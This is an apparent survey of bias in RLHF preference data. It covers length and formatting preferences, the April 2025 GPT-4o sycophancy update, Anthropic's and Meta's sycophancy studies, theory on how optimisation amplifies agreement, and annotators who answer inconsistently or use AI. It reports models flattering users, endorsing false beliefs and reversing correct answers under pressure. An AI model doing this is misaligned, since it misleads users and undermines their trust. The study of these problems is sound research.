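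At its published strength, the same correction also appeared to replace one style bias with another. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the share containing Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, was 70%, up from 62% under ordinary DPO.

MultiPref's annotators preferred the formatted answer in about 73% of the pairs where only one answer was formatted, which is about as often as they preferred the longer answer. Yet ordinary DPO raised the share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. The size of an imbalance in the data therefore doesn't reliably predict how much training will amplify it.

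BA-DPO produced about as good a model with one shared bias for all annotators as with a separate bias for each, because the policy has no information about who will judge its answers. The individual estimates could still help a developer find strongly biased annotators. When researchers simulated annotators with known biases, the estimates closely matched the true values.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes can be used to measure how annotators' biases differ, but not how biased the annotators are as a group. If everyone favours long answers equally, the votes look the same whether length is a real merit or a shared bias. Someone therefore has to decide how common a feature like this should be in the model's answers. By default, BA-DPO keeps it about as common as in the starting model's answers, which preserves any bias that model already had.

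### Familiar wording

BA-DPO can correct only a feature that the developer names and can measure in each answer, so familiarity is harder to handle. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* attributes part of the sameness of chatbot answers to typicality bias, annotators' systematic preference for typical text over unusual text. The paper's remedy changes the prompt rather than the training. A user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

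A preference for familiar text may be partly justified, since unusual text is often worse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that making a model's word choices more random adds more incoherence than originality. The paper found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. A model's narrow style is therefore weak evidence of what it will reward in others' writing. However, earlier work found that AI judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it.

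### When style is what people want

A long answer may contain more of what the user needs, and a list may be easier to use, so length and formatting are not always distractions. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government website where people compare chatbots, describes stylistic bias as hard to separate from genuine preference when users can ask anything.

The same answer can also suit one situation and not another. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people judged identical answers as text or as audio. When one prompt asked for an interesting fact about fish, one answer gave three. Someone who read it praised the extra facts, while someone who heard it complained that it had gone off course.

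The best evidence suggests that people really do prefer lists. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the list about as often as the reward models did, even though the two versions were meant to have the same content. The instructions may have inflated this result, because they told participants to pay close attention to both content and formatting. The experiment also used short questions, and lists may work less well for arguments whose steps depend on one another.

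People appear to want the extra content in longer answers, not the extra words. They rejected padding about two thirds of the time, but correcting for length as if it were all padding also does harm. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues of two such corrections. One balanced the training data for length, and the other split the reward model's score into length and quality parts and dropped the length part. Both weakened the link between length and score, but made the model less accurate overall at predicting human choices. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, they more than doubled the failure rate.

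Bu and colleagues had more success with a reward model that learned from each prompt how much length should count. An AI judge preferred the resulting policy's answers in 37% of cases and an uncorrected policy's answers in 28%, although the corrected policy's answers were 13% shorter. This supports correcting for length prompt by prompt, but the evidence comes from a single training run.

Assertiveness is the clearest bias of the three. People who choose an answer because its confident tone hid an error have made a mistake by their own standards, and would probably choose differently once they saw the error. People who prefer lists haven't overlooked an error of this kind. Developers could test other features by showing annotators what they overlooked and asking them to choose again.

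## Flattery: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the data behind it

An answer can also win approval by telling people they are right. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's claim, work or self-assessment when it calls for correction or qualification. Agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy, and neither is sympathy for someone who has had a bad day. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic, withdrew it within days, and partly blamed its use of users' ratings.

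### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished by Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

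OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that as well as flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI treated this as a safety problem, partly because many more people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

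ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give in chats. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

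Some invented numbers show how a new signal can change which answer training favors. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points below an honest one on the primary signal and 0.5 points above it on the ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.14 points lower. If the primary signal has 60%, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.02 points higher, so training favors it even though its scores on the two signals are the same as before.

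Ratings like these are also poorer evidence than comparisons, because the user sees only one answer and chooses whether to rate it. A thumbs-down is often useful, since it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because someone just told that a weak business plan is brilliant may not know what a better answer would have said.

OpenAI did not publish separate results for each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much the user ratings contributed to the flattery. It also did not say what the primary signal consisted of. The incident is a good warning about training on user ratings, but much weaker evidence about the comparisons that paid annotators make.

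### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before release. It released the update on the strength of the users' reactions, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

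The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users reward agreement, a model trained partly on their ratings will look better on those measures as it becomes more sycophantic. A useful test needed a different standard, such as known answers to questions the user gets wrong.

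In its second post, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the user trials look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. The first post had promised to offer more choice of personality and to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

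The promise about releases addresses what went wrong more directly than the one about satisfaction, because people may stay satisfied with a model that flatters them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, which found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with others.

### Earlier evidence from Anthropic

Researchers had suspected that human feedback encouraged sycophancy well before the incident. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, began by showing that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta adjusted their answers to please the user. One prompt asked Claude 2 to comment on an explanation of why the sun looks white from space. Claude 2 called the explanation a strong scientific argument when the user claimed to like it, but found a flawed premise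 when the user claimed to dislike it. Users could also make the assistants back down by asking "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 then admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4 on 42%, often after a correct answer.

To see whether preference data could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, funnier or closer to the user's views. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected the annotators' choices when the others were equal. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset.

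No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most influential features, although assertiveness mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped, so the annotators rewarded both truthfulness and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that people use only ten percent of their brains, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the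 time.

The 95% figure exaggerates the problem. The sycophantic answers were long and persuasive, each the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections came with no explanation, so some of the preference must have been for detail. The researchers also defined the hardest misconceptions as those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so its reward model may have been wrong about the facts in those cases rather than favoring flattery.

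The researchers showed people the sycophantic answers alongside the explained corrections. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's conversation, so the sycophantic answer wasn't flattering them personally, and the result is stronger evidence that people are swayed by persuasive falsehoods than that they like being flattered.

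Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three kinds that the researchers measured, though the model selected less sycophantic answers when its input began with a request for truthfulness than when it did not. But two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and the example answers had probably also contributed.

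### When optimisation increases agreement

These mixed results raise the question of when optimisation makes a model more or less sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition from the training objective described at the start. Their β is the reciprocal of the β in earlier sections, so a larger value means stronger optimisation. InstructGPT's 0.02 would be 50.

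For a given prompt, the objective becomes

E_π[r] − (1/β) · D_KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π_base is the starting model and E_π is the average over the policy's answers. The divergence is the average of log(π/π_base), and r equals (1/β) · log e^(βr). The two terms therefore combine into

−(1/β) · E_π[ log( π / (π_base · e^(βr)) ) ]

The product π_base · e^(βr) is not a probability distribution, because it need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, makes it one. The objective is then a constant minus 1/β times the divergence between π and this new distribution. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions match, so the best possible policy is the reweighted one used earlier for divided annotators:

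π_β(y) = π_base(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z, where Z = E_base[e^(βr)]

Training in this idealised form invents no new answers and only reweights those the base model could already give.

Now let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The trained policy endorses the belief at a rate of E_base[A · e^(βr)] / Z. Subtracting the base model's rate, E_base[A], gives

change in endorsement = Cov_base(A, e^(βr)) / Z

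The covariance is positive when endorsing answers carry a higher average weight than correcting ones. Since Z is always positive, endorsement rises when the covariance is positive and falls when it is negative. The derivation uses nothing specific to sycophancy, so the same formula holds for length, hedging or any other trait.

### A worked example

Suppose the base model endorses a certain false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Annotators prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time, which again means a score gap of ln 1.5, or 0.41. If all endorsing answers get one reward and all correcting answers get another, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(0.41β), or 1.5^β. With β = 1, the odds rise from 0.3/0.7 to 0.45/0.7, and the policy endorses the belief 39% of the time.

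The table adds two variations. In one, annotators prefer the correction 60:40. In the other, they prefer the endorsement, but the base model gives it only 1% of the time.

| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators favour endorsement | 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| Annotators favour correction | 30% | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| Endorsement rare at first | 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

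Optimisation can remove sycophancy as effectively as it creates it, depending on which way the annotators' slight preference leans. Shapira and colleagues point out that a base model confident in its own knowledge is nearly immune, because it gives few answers endorsing the user's view for optimisation to amplify. But the last row shows that while a rare answer stays rare under weak optimisation, strong optimisation can make it common.

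A preference for agreement does not cancel out in a politically balanced dataset. A model may agree both with a user who believes a claim and with one who denies it, and annotators may favour both answers. The reward model can then learn to score agreement highly, whatever the user says.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why annotators might choose this way. An answer that agrees with the user can seem kinder, even to an annotator who knows the user is wrong. Or the annotator may share the user's mistake. The second reason should apply most strongly when people judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that such data produces more sycophantic models than data from independent annotators. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings are data of this kind, since users rate answers to their own messages.

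### Where the prediction can fail

The formula assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and can assign any score to any answer, and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions. The worked example also assumes equal rewards within each group, which the general theorem does not need.

Unequal rewards can reverse the effect. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 1, while 10% of the correcting answers are superb and score 5, and the other correcting answers score 0. The correcting answers average only 0.5, so weak optimisation favours endorsement, which rises from 30% to 31% at β = 0.1. At β = 1 the few superb corrections are weighted so heavily that endorsement falls to 7%. Shapira and colleagues give a general version of this case, and it may help explain why optimisation reduced some kinds of sycophancy in the Anthropic experiments.

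How often the endorsing answer wins is also an imperfect guide. A few heavy losses can lower the average score of endorsing answers even when most of them win. When no set of scores reproduces the annotators' choices, as with circular preferences, the fitted scores can be higher for correcting answers even though a direct measure of the annotators' bias shows a preference for endorsement.

### Tests with open reward models

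Shapira and colleagues then checked how often reward models favour answers that endorse the user's view. They took factual questions from a test set published by Sharma and colleagues, which adds a user's mistaken suggestion or "Are you sure?" to the questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

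On 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The rates were similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones did no better. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so the reward models did not favour flattery in general.

The researchers split the prompts into those where the reward model favoured endorsement and those where it favoured correction. They then had a different language model write several new answers to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the first group of prompts and less so on the second. This is what the theory predicts, and a score gap measured on one model's answers carried over to another's. But the agreement is not very surprising, because the same reward model both divided the prompts and chose the answers. The researchers also report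 that a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from, but they compared only one pair of models.

The 30% to 40% figure also has problems. The instructions that produced endorsing answers may have made them warmer, more confident, longer or shorter. Reward models respond to such features, as the previous section showed, and the researchers did not control for them. Some prompts also contain no real error, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

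### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing endorsement, and prove that the resulting policy stays as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would produce:

λ = max{ 0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀) }

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the average over its correcting answers. In the worked example m₁/m₀ is 1.5^β, so λ is 0.41 at every β. At that value the penalty exactly cancels the annotators' preference, and the policy still endorses the belief 30% of the time, like the base model. The penalty keeps training from amplifying the sycophancy, but reducing the rate below 30% would take a larger one.

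Calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. Recognising those prompts, and the answers that endorse the belief, is harder. An answer can support a mistaken premise by leaving something out, and during training the policy may learn kinds of agreement that the detector misses. Developers would also have to check that the penalty did not create another fault, as the length penalty did in the experiment described earlier. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal when choosing among several answers.

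### Meta's audit of three datasets

The theory leaves open how strongly real annotators favour agreement. In October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta published an audit of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim, nearly 42,000 in all.

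An AI grader first judged whether each claim was valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or impossible to verify, among other categories. It then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. For each pair, the researchers recorded whether people preferred the more or the less agreeable answer. The net margin is the difference between the shares of pairs with each result.

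| Preferred answer was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Net margin (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |

Much of this preference was reasonable. When the user made a valid factual claim, people preferred agreement by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and a model ought to agree with such claims. People also avoided answers that challenged a user without good reason. In Chatbot Arena the margin against these answers was 4.1 points, about twice the 2.0-point margin in favour of unwarranted agreement.

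The datasets differed most when the user's claim was invalid. On invalid claims about morals or other people, the margin in favor of agreement was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters thus strongly preferred agreement on questions where it can do harm. But when users with invalid claims invited criticism, Chatbot Arena's margin was −3.5 points, so its voters do not always reward agreement.

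Community Alignment also shows the problem. Among its American annotators, the margin on invalid factual claims was +10.1 points. That figure is based on only 375 pairs, or about 125 choices, since each choice among four answers yields three pairs.

The grader adds uncertainty to all of these results. On 299 test answers, it matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time, and in every error it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority found none. Different AI graders gave the same verdict on which answer in a pair was more agreeable only 54% to 61% of the time, with ties allowed as a verdict. The overall pattern was still the same with three different graders, with a margin of 7 to 11 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 points in Community Alignment.

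The audit also doesn't control for other differences between the answers. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, and voters may have preferred the more agreeable answer because it was better in some other way. Sharma and colleagues' regression controlled for other features, but it did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Both analyses found that HH-RLHF's annotators tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user, so that result doesn't depend on either method alone.

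### Whether the two papers conflict

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators like agreement. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences that training amplifies. The two positions are compatible because the theorem describes how training affects a preference of any size, while the audit measures how large the preference is.

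The audit's small margins are also less reassuring than they look, because in most pairs both answers agree inappropriately or neither does. The reward model can't learn from these pairs which kind of answer should score higher, so only the remaining pairs matter for the theorem. The next table applies the formula from the worked example to the remaining pairs, again starting from a model that endorses a false belief 30% of the time.

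| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred answer agrees inappropriately | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the other answer does | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Share of these pairs won by inappropriate agreement | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Endorsement after training, β = 1 | 37% | 35% | 30% |
| Endorsement after training, β = 10 | 91% | 78% | 33% |

HH-RLHF's margin of about two points corresponds to a 58:42 preference, close to the 60:40 of the worked example. Community Alignment's preference is too small to distinguish from none. The last two rows illustrate scale and are not forecasts. They assume that inappropriate agreement is all the reward model learns about these answers, and the grader's errors affect them too. Meta's researchers trained no models on the three datasets, so nobody has checked whether such preferences produce models this different.

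Averages over a whole dataset also hide differences between types of question. A reward model can learn to reward agreement on moral questions and correction on factual ones. In Chatbot Arena, a margin of 23.4 points on invalid moral claims means the more agreeable answer won at least 62% of the pairs in which the two differed. Training on such votes could produce a model that corrects users' factual errors but endorses their invalid moral claims.

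That resembles OpenAI's description of the April update as fuelling anger and impulsive decisions. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is also the closest to ChatGPT's ratings, since both come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The resemblance is suggestive at best, because Chatbot Arena's voters compare two answers while ChatGPT's users rate one, and OpenAI has not released the ratings.

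The papers differ more over what to do. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for non-human feedback, such as explicit rules or oversight by other models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting preferences from more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so that it does not reward agreement where users need correction. The audit gives more support to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' approach, since Community Alignment also consists of human choices and hardly favours inappropriate agreement. Replacing human annotators may not solve the problem, since Meta's experiments found that AI graders can reward agreement too. But Community Alignment differs from the other datasets in its annotators, its instructions and the range of answers on offer, and the audit cannot show which of these made the difference.

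Finished models vary at least as much as the datasets do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave 14 models 3,298 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, without any user profile. GPT-4o agreed inappropriately with 28% of them and the later GPT-5.2 with about 5%. Rates across all the models ranged from 0.2% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers can evidently make models that resist this kind of pressure, but they have not disclosed enough about their training for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement came from better preference data.

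## Labels that do not record a preference: inconsistent annotators and raters who used AI

Some labels in a preference dataset do not record any preference, not even a biased one such as a liking for flattery. They look like all the other labels, but the annotator had no view and chose anyway, or a chatbot made the choice.

### Answers without an opinion

Survey researchers met this problem in the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many people might as well have answered at random. Researchers call an answer with no real opinion behind it a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can sharply change a survey's results.

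Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators do the same. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate". Someone who constructs a preference is weighing real considerations, but may weigh different ones next time. Their label still carries some information about their values, unlike a label that reflects a non-attitude.

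The paper's tests ask for the same judgment again after changing something that should not matter.

| What changes | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|
| The occasion | A non-attitude |
| The wording | A constructed preference |
| The order of the two answers | Hasty judging |
| The example, with the same value at stake | No settled position |

Ghafouri and colleagues treat ratings within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale as the same. Their tests separate the categories less neatly than the table implies. They acknowledge that non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap, and they use the content being rated to decide between them. When someone's ratings vary widely, they call it a non-attitude if the content is a greeting, since there is little to have a view about, and a constructed preference if it concerns a controversial question.

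Repeating a question also cannot reveal that annotators understand it differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can still give the same answer each time they are asked.

### What the tests found

Most preference datasets are unsuitable for this purpose because the same annotator rarely judges the same answer twice. The researchers used two that allow it, at least roughly: PRISM, whose participants rated chatbot replies on a slider, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

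PRISM found 683 pairs of nearly identical items in which the same participant had rated both, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same prompt and the same answer. In the others, the participant may have had a good reason to give different scores.

The researchers then narrowed the 65 pairs to the 44 in which the same model had written the answer, and sorted these by hand. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled view. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or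 evasive.

These examples do not show how often identical pairs received different scores, because the paper does not report how many received similar ones. PRISM's participants could also see up to four replies to an opening prompt, so they may have scored a greeting relative to the other replies. The researchers considered content when sorting the inconsistencies, so it is unsurprising that they classified every one about greetings and small talk as a non-attitude.

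The PluriHarms test used three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. An annotator's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse than the other, but annotators rated the milder one more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases.

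With only seven pairs, these percentages depend heavily on the wording of a few prompts. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. Both prompts in one pair are about how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, but only one adds "without exploiting them". An annotator could judge the two differently for that reason without being inconsistent.

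### Removing inconsistent annotators

The paper's best-known result is that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. It rests on a different measure from the tests above. For each annotator and each type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within that type / variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings

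A value near 1 means that an annotator's ratings within one type of harm vary about as much as a random selection of their ratings. The researchers averaged these values for each annotator and compared the more consistent half of the annotators with the less consistent half.

Both headline numbers need correcting. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

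The flipped labels come from simulated panels of five annotators, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The paper does not show how it calculated the 18.6% figure. The 17 and 11 together would be 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, while the 17 alone are about 11%. Panels from two randomly chosen halves would also disagree on some prompts, and the paper does not report how many.

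More importantly, the more consistent annotators tended to rate content as more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. If inconsistency were random noise around a shared view, the more and less consistent halves of the annotators would have had similar average ratings.

But the measure itself may produce some of this correlation. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from mild to severe, and a careful annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If this annotator's ratings across all prompts are about as spread out, the ratio is close to 1, which the paper interprets as weak or absent preferences. An annotator who rates all five at 90, but rates other types of harm lower, gets a ratio of 0 and a higher average. The second annotator looks more consistent, though the first may have read the prompts more closely.

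### When filtering discards information

Many researchers think variation in labels is worth keeping, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises their work. Plank argued that variation in human labels is often informative rather than noise. Davani and colleagues showed that models that preserve individual annotators' perspectives can outperform majority voting on subjective tasks.

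In principle, this does not conflict with Ghafouri and colleagues' argument. They object to labels on which a person contradicts themselves, whereas Plank and Davani and colleagues defend disagreement between people. Someone with a firm minority view will give the same answer when a question is repeated, and so will pass the consistency test. A filter based on agreement with other annotators would remove that person, which is a good reason to prefer repeated questions.

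Even so, filtering out inconsistent annotators can change whose views count. In PluriHarms, it would remove many of the more permissive annotators, whatever the reason for their inconsistency. It would not obviously remove any demographic group, since age, race, politics and similar traits barely predicted inconsistency among the 97 annotators in that analysis, though the sample is too small to rule out modest effects.

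Annotators who mostly judge hard questions will also look less reliable than those who judge simple ones, because constructed preferences arise where legitimate considerations conflict. Anthropic had a similar problem with agreement scores, which tended to be lower for annotators who discussed difficult topics. Comparing annotators only on the same items would help, as would letting them answer "unsure".

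Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding non-attitudes and giving partial weight to less stable preferences, but they have not tested whether either step improves a reward model. In their example, collecting the evidence by repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings, at 50 cents each, adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### When working conditions push everyone the same way

Repeating a question can reveal an annotator who answers inconsistently, but not a group whose judgments have all shifted in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this possible shift rater state bias. They use "state" to mean an annotator's mood, attention and emotional control at the time of judging, which stressful work might alter for long periods. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their choices may shift together.

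In the Bradley–Terry model, this means that the scores behind a choice depend on the annotator's state s. The reward model learns from the average over all the states in the data:

P(A preferred to B) = average over s of σ(r_A(s) − r_B(s))

Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bad week, and the chatbot could give a soothing reply or a practical one. Rested annotators are evenly divided, but strained annotators pick the soothing reply 70% of the time. If strained annotators make half of all choices, the soothing reply wins 60% of comparisons and scores 0.41 higher than the practical one. Hiring more people under the same conditions does not remove this lead, just as it does not remove the shared bias toward long answers.

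The agreement rate would mislead a developer who used it to measure quality. Two rested annotators agree on this pair 50% of the time, while two strained annotators agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so the strained annotators would appear to be doing better work.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have proposed rater state bias but have not yet measured it. Their paper sets out five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, which would look for signs such as early, intense emotional validation in the answers of finished models. Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because a model's style has many possible causes.

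Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful material, not from people who compare ordinary answers. Strain from labeling could affect comparisons if the same workers do both. Public datasets rarely record how long annotators had been working or what they had seen before, but a data vendor could test for this by having annotators repeat some comparisons at the start and end of a shift.

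### OpenAI's contractors

In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that people who rate AI output for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the rating. The article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), relies on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. All three said reviewers must not use AI, and two said people had lost work for doing so. One contractor admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

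The data vendors that hire these contractors, not OpenAI, removed them. Two of the people Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published a week earlier, describes a project in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the answers. One of their tasks is to check that ChatGPT is not too sycophantic. A contractor who uses a chatbot for this check may defeat its purpose, since AI graders can also reward unwarranted agreement.

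One internal document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work rather than use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. Warning signs include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions to contractors, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

Apart from speed, these signs appear in written comments, so they cannot reveal AI use when a rater only chooses between A and B. The article does not report whether the dismissed contractors let AI choose their ratings or only had it write their comments. The difference matters because someone who picks an answer and then asks a chatbot to phrase the reasons has still recorded a preference.

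A fourth contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, reported either choosing at random or picking the worst output to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too.

Simple arithmetic supports that doubt. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. If 10% of the labels are replaced with random ones, A wins 77% of the time and the gap falls to 1.21. If that 10% comes instead from saboteurs who pick whichever answer they think is worse, A still wins 74% of the time, with a gap of 1.05.

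Labels from a chatbot can do more damage because their errors tend to favour the same kind of answer. Suppose people are evenly divided on a set of pairs, and a chatbot that always picks the longer answer supplies 10% of the labels. The longer answer then wins 55% of the time. In the earlier example, the same slight imbalance led a reward model to favour length on every prompt.

Consistency tests may also miss labels that came from a chatbot. Someone who clicks at random will often contradict themselves, but a chatbot given the same pair of responses twice will often choose the same one. Annotators who use the same chatbot will also tend to agree with each other, so they could look like the most reliable people on a project.

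AI labels are not always worse than human ones, and developers often use AI feedback openly. A developer that chooses an AI grader can test it for known biases. But when raters use AI without the developer's knowledge, the developer pays human rates for AI judgments and treats them as independent human evidence.

### How common AI use may be

Cox gives no rate, and the estimates available from other kinds of crowdwork are mostly for written answers. The best known is from 2023, when Veselovsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to write summaries and used a classifier to detect ChatGPT's writing. *Some crowdworkers are using ChatGPT to generate data*, a news summary of the study, reports that 15 of the 46 summaries (33%) were at least 98% likely to be ChatGPT's and 21 (46%) were at least 50% likely. The sample was small, and summarising is tedious for people but easy for a language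 model, so workers may be less tempted to use one on other tasks.

Later figures are similar. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. In their own survey of researchers, mostly in language technology, 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers had noticed AI use.

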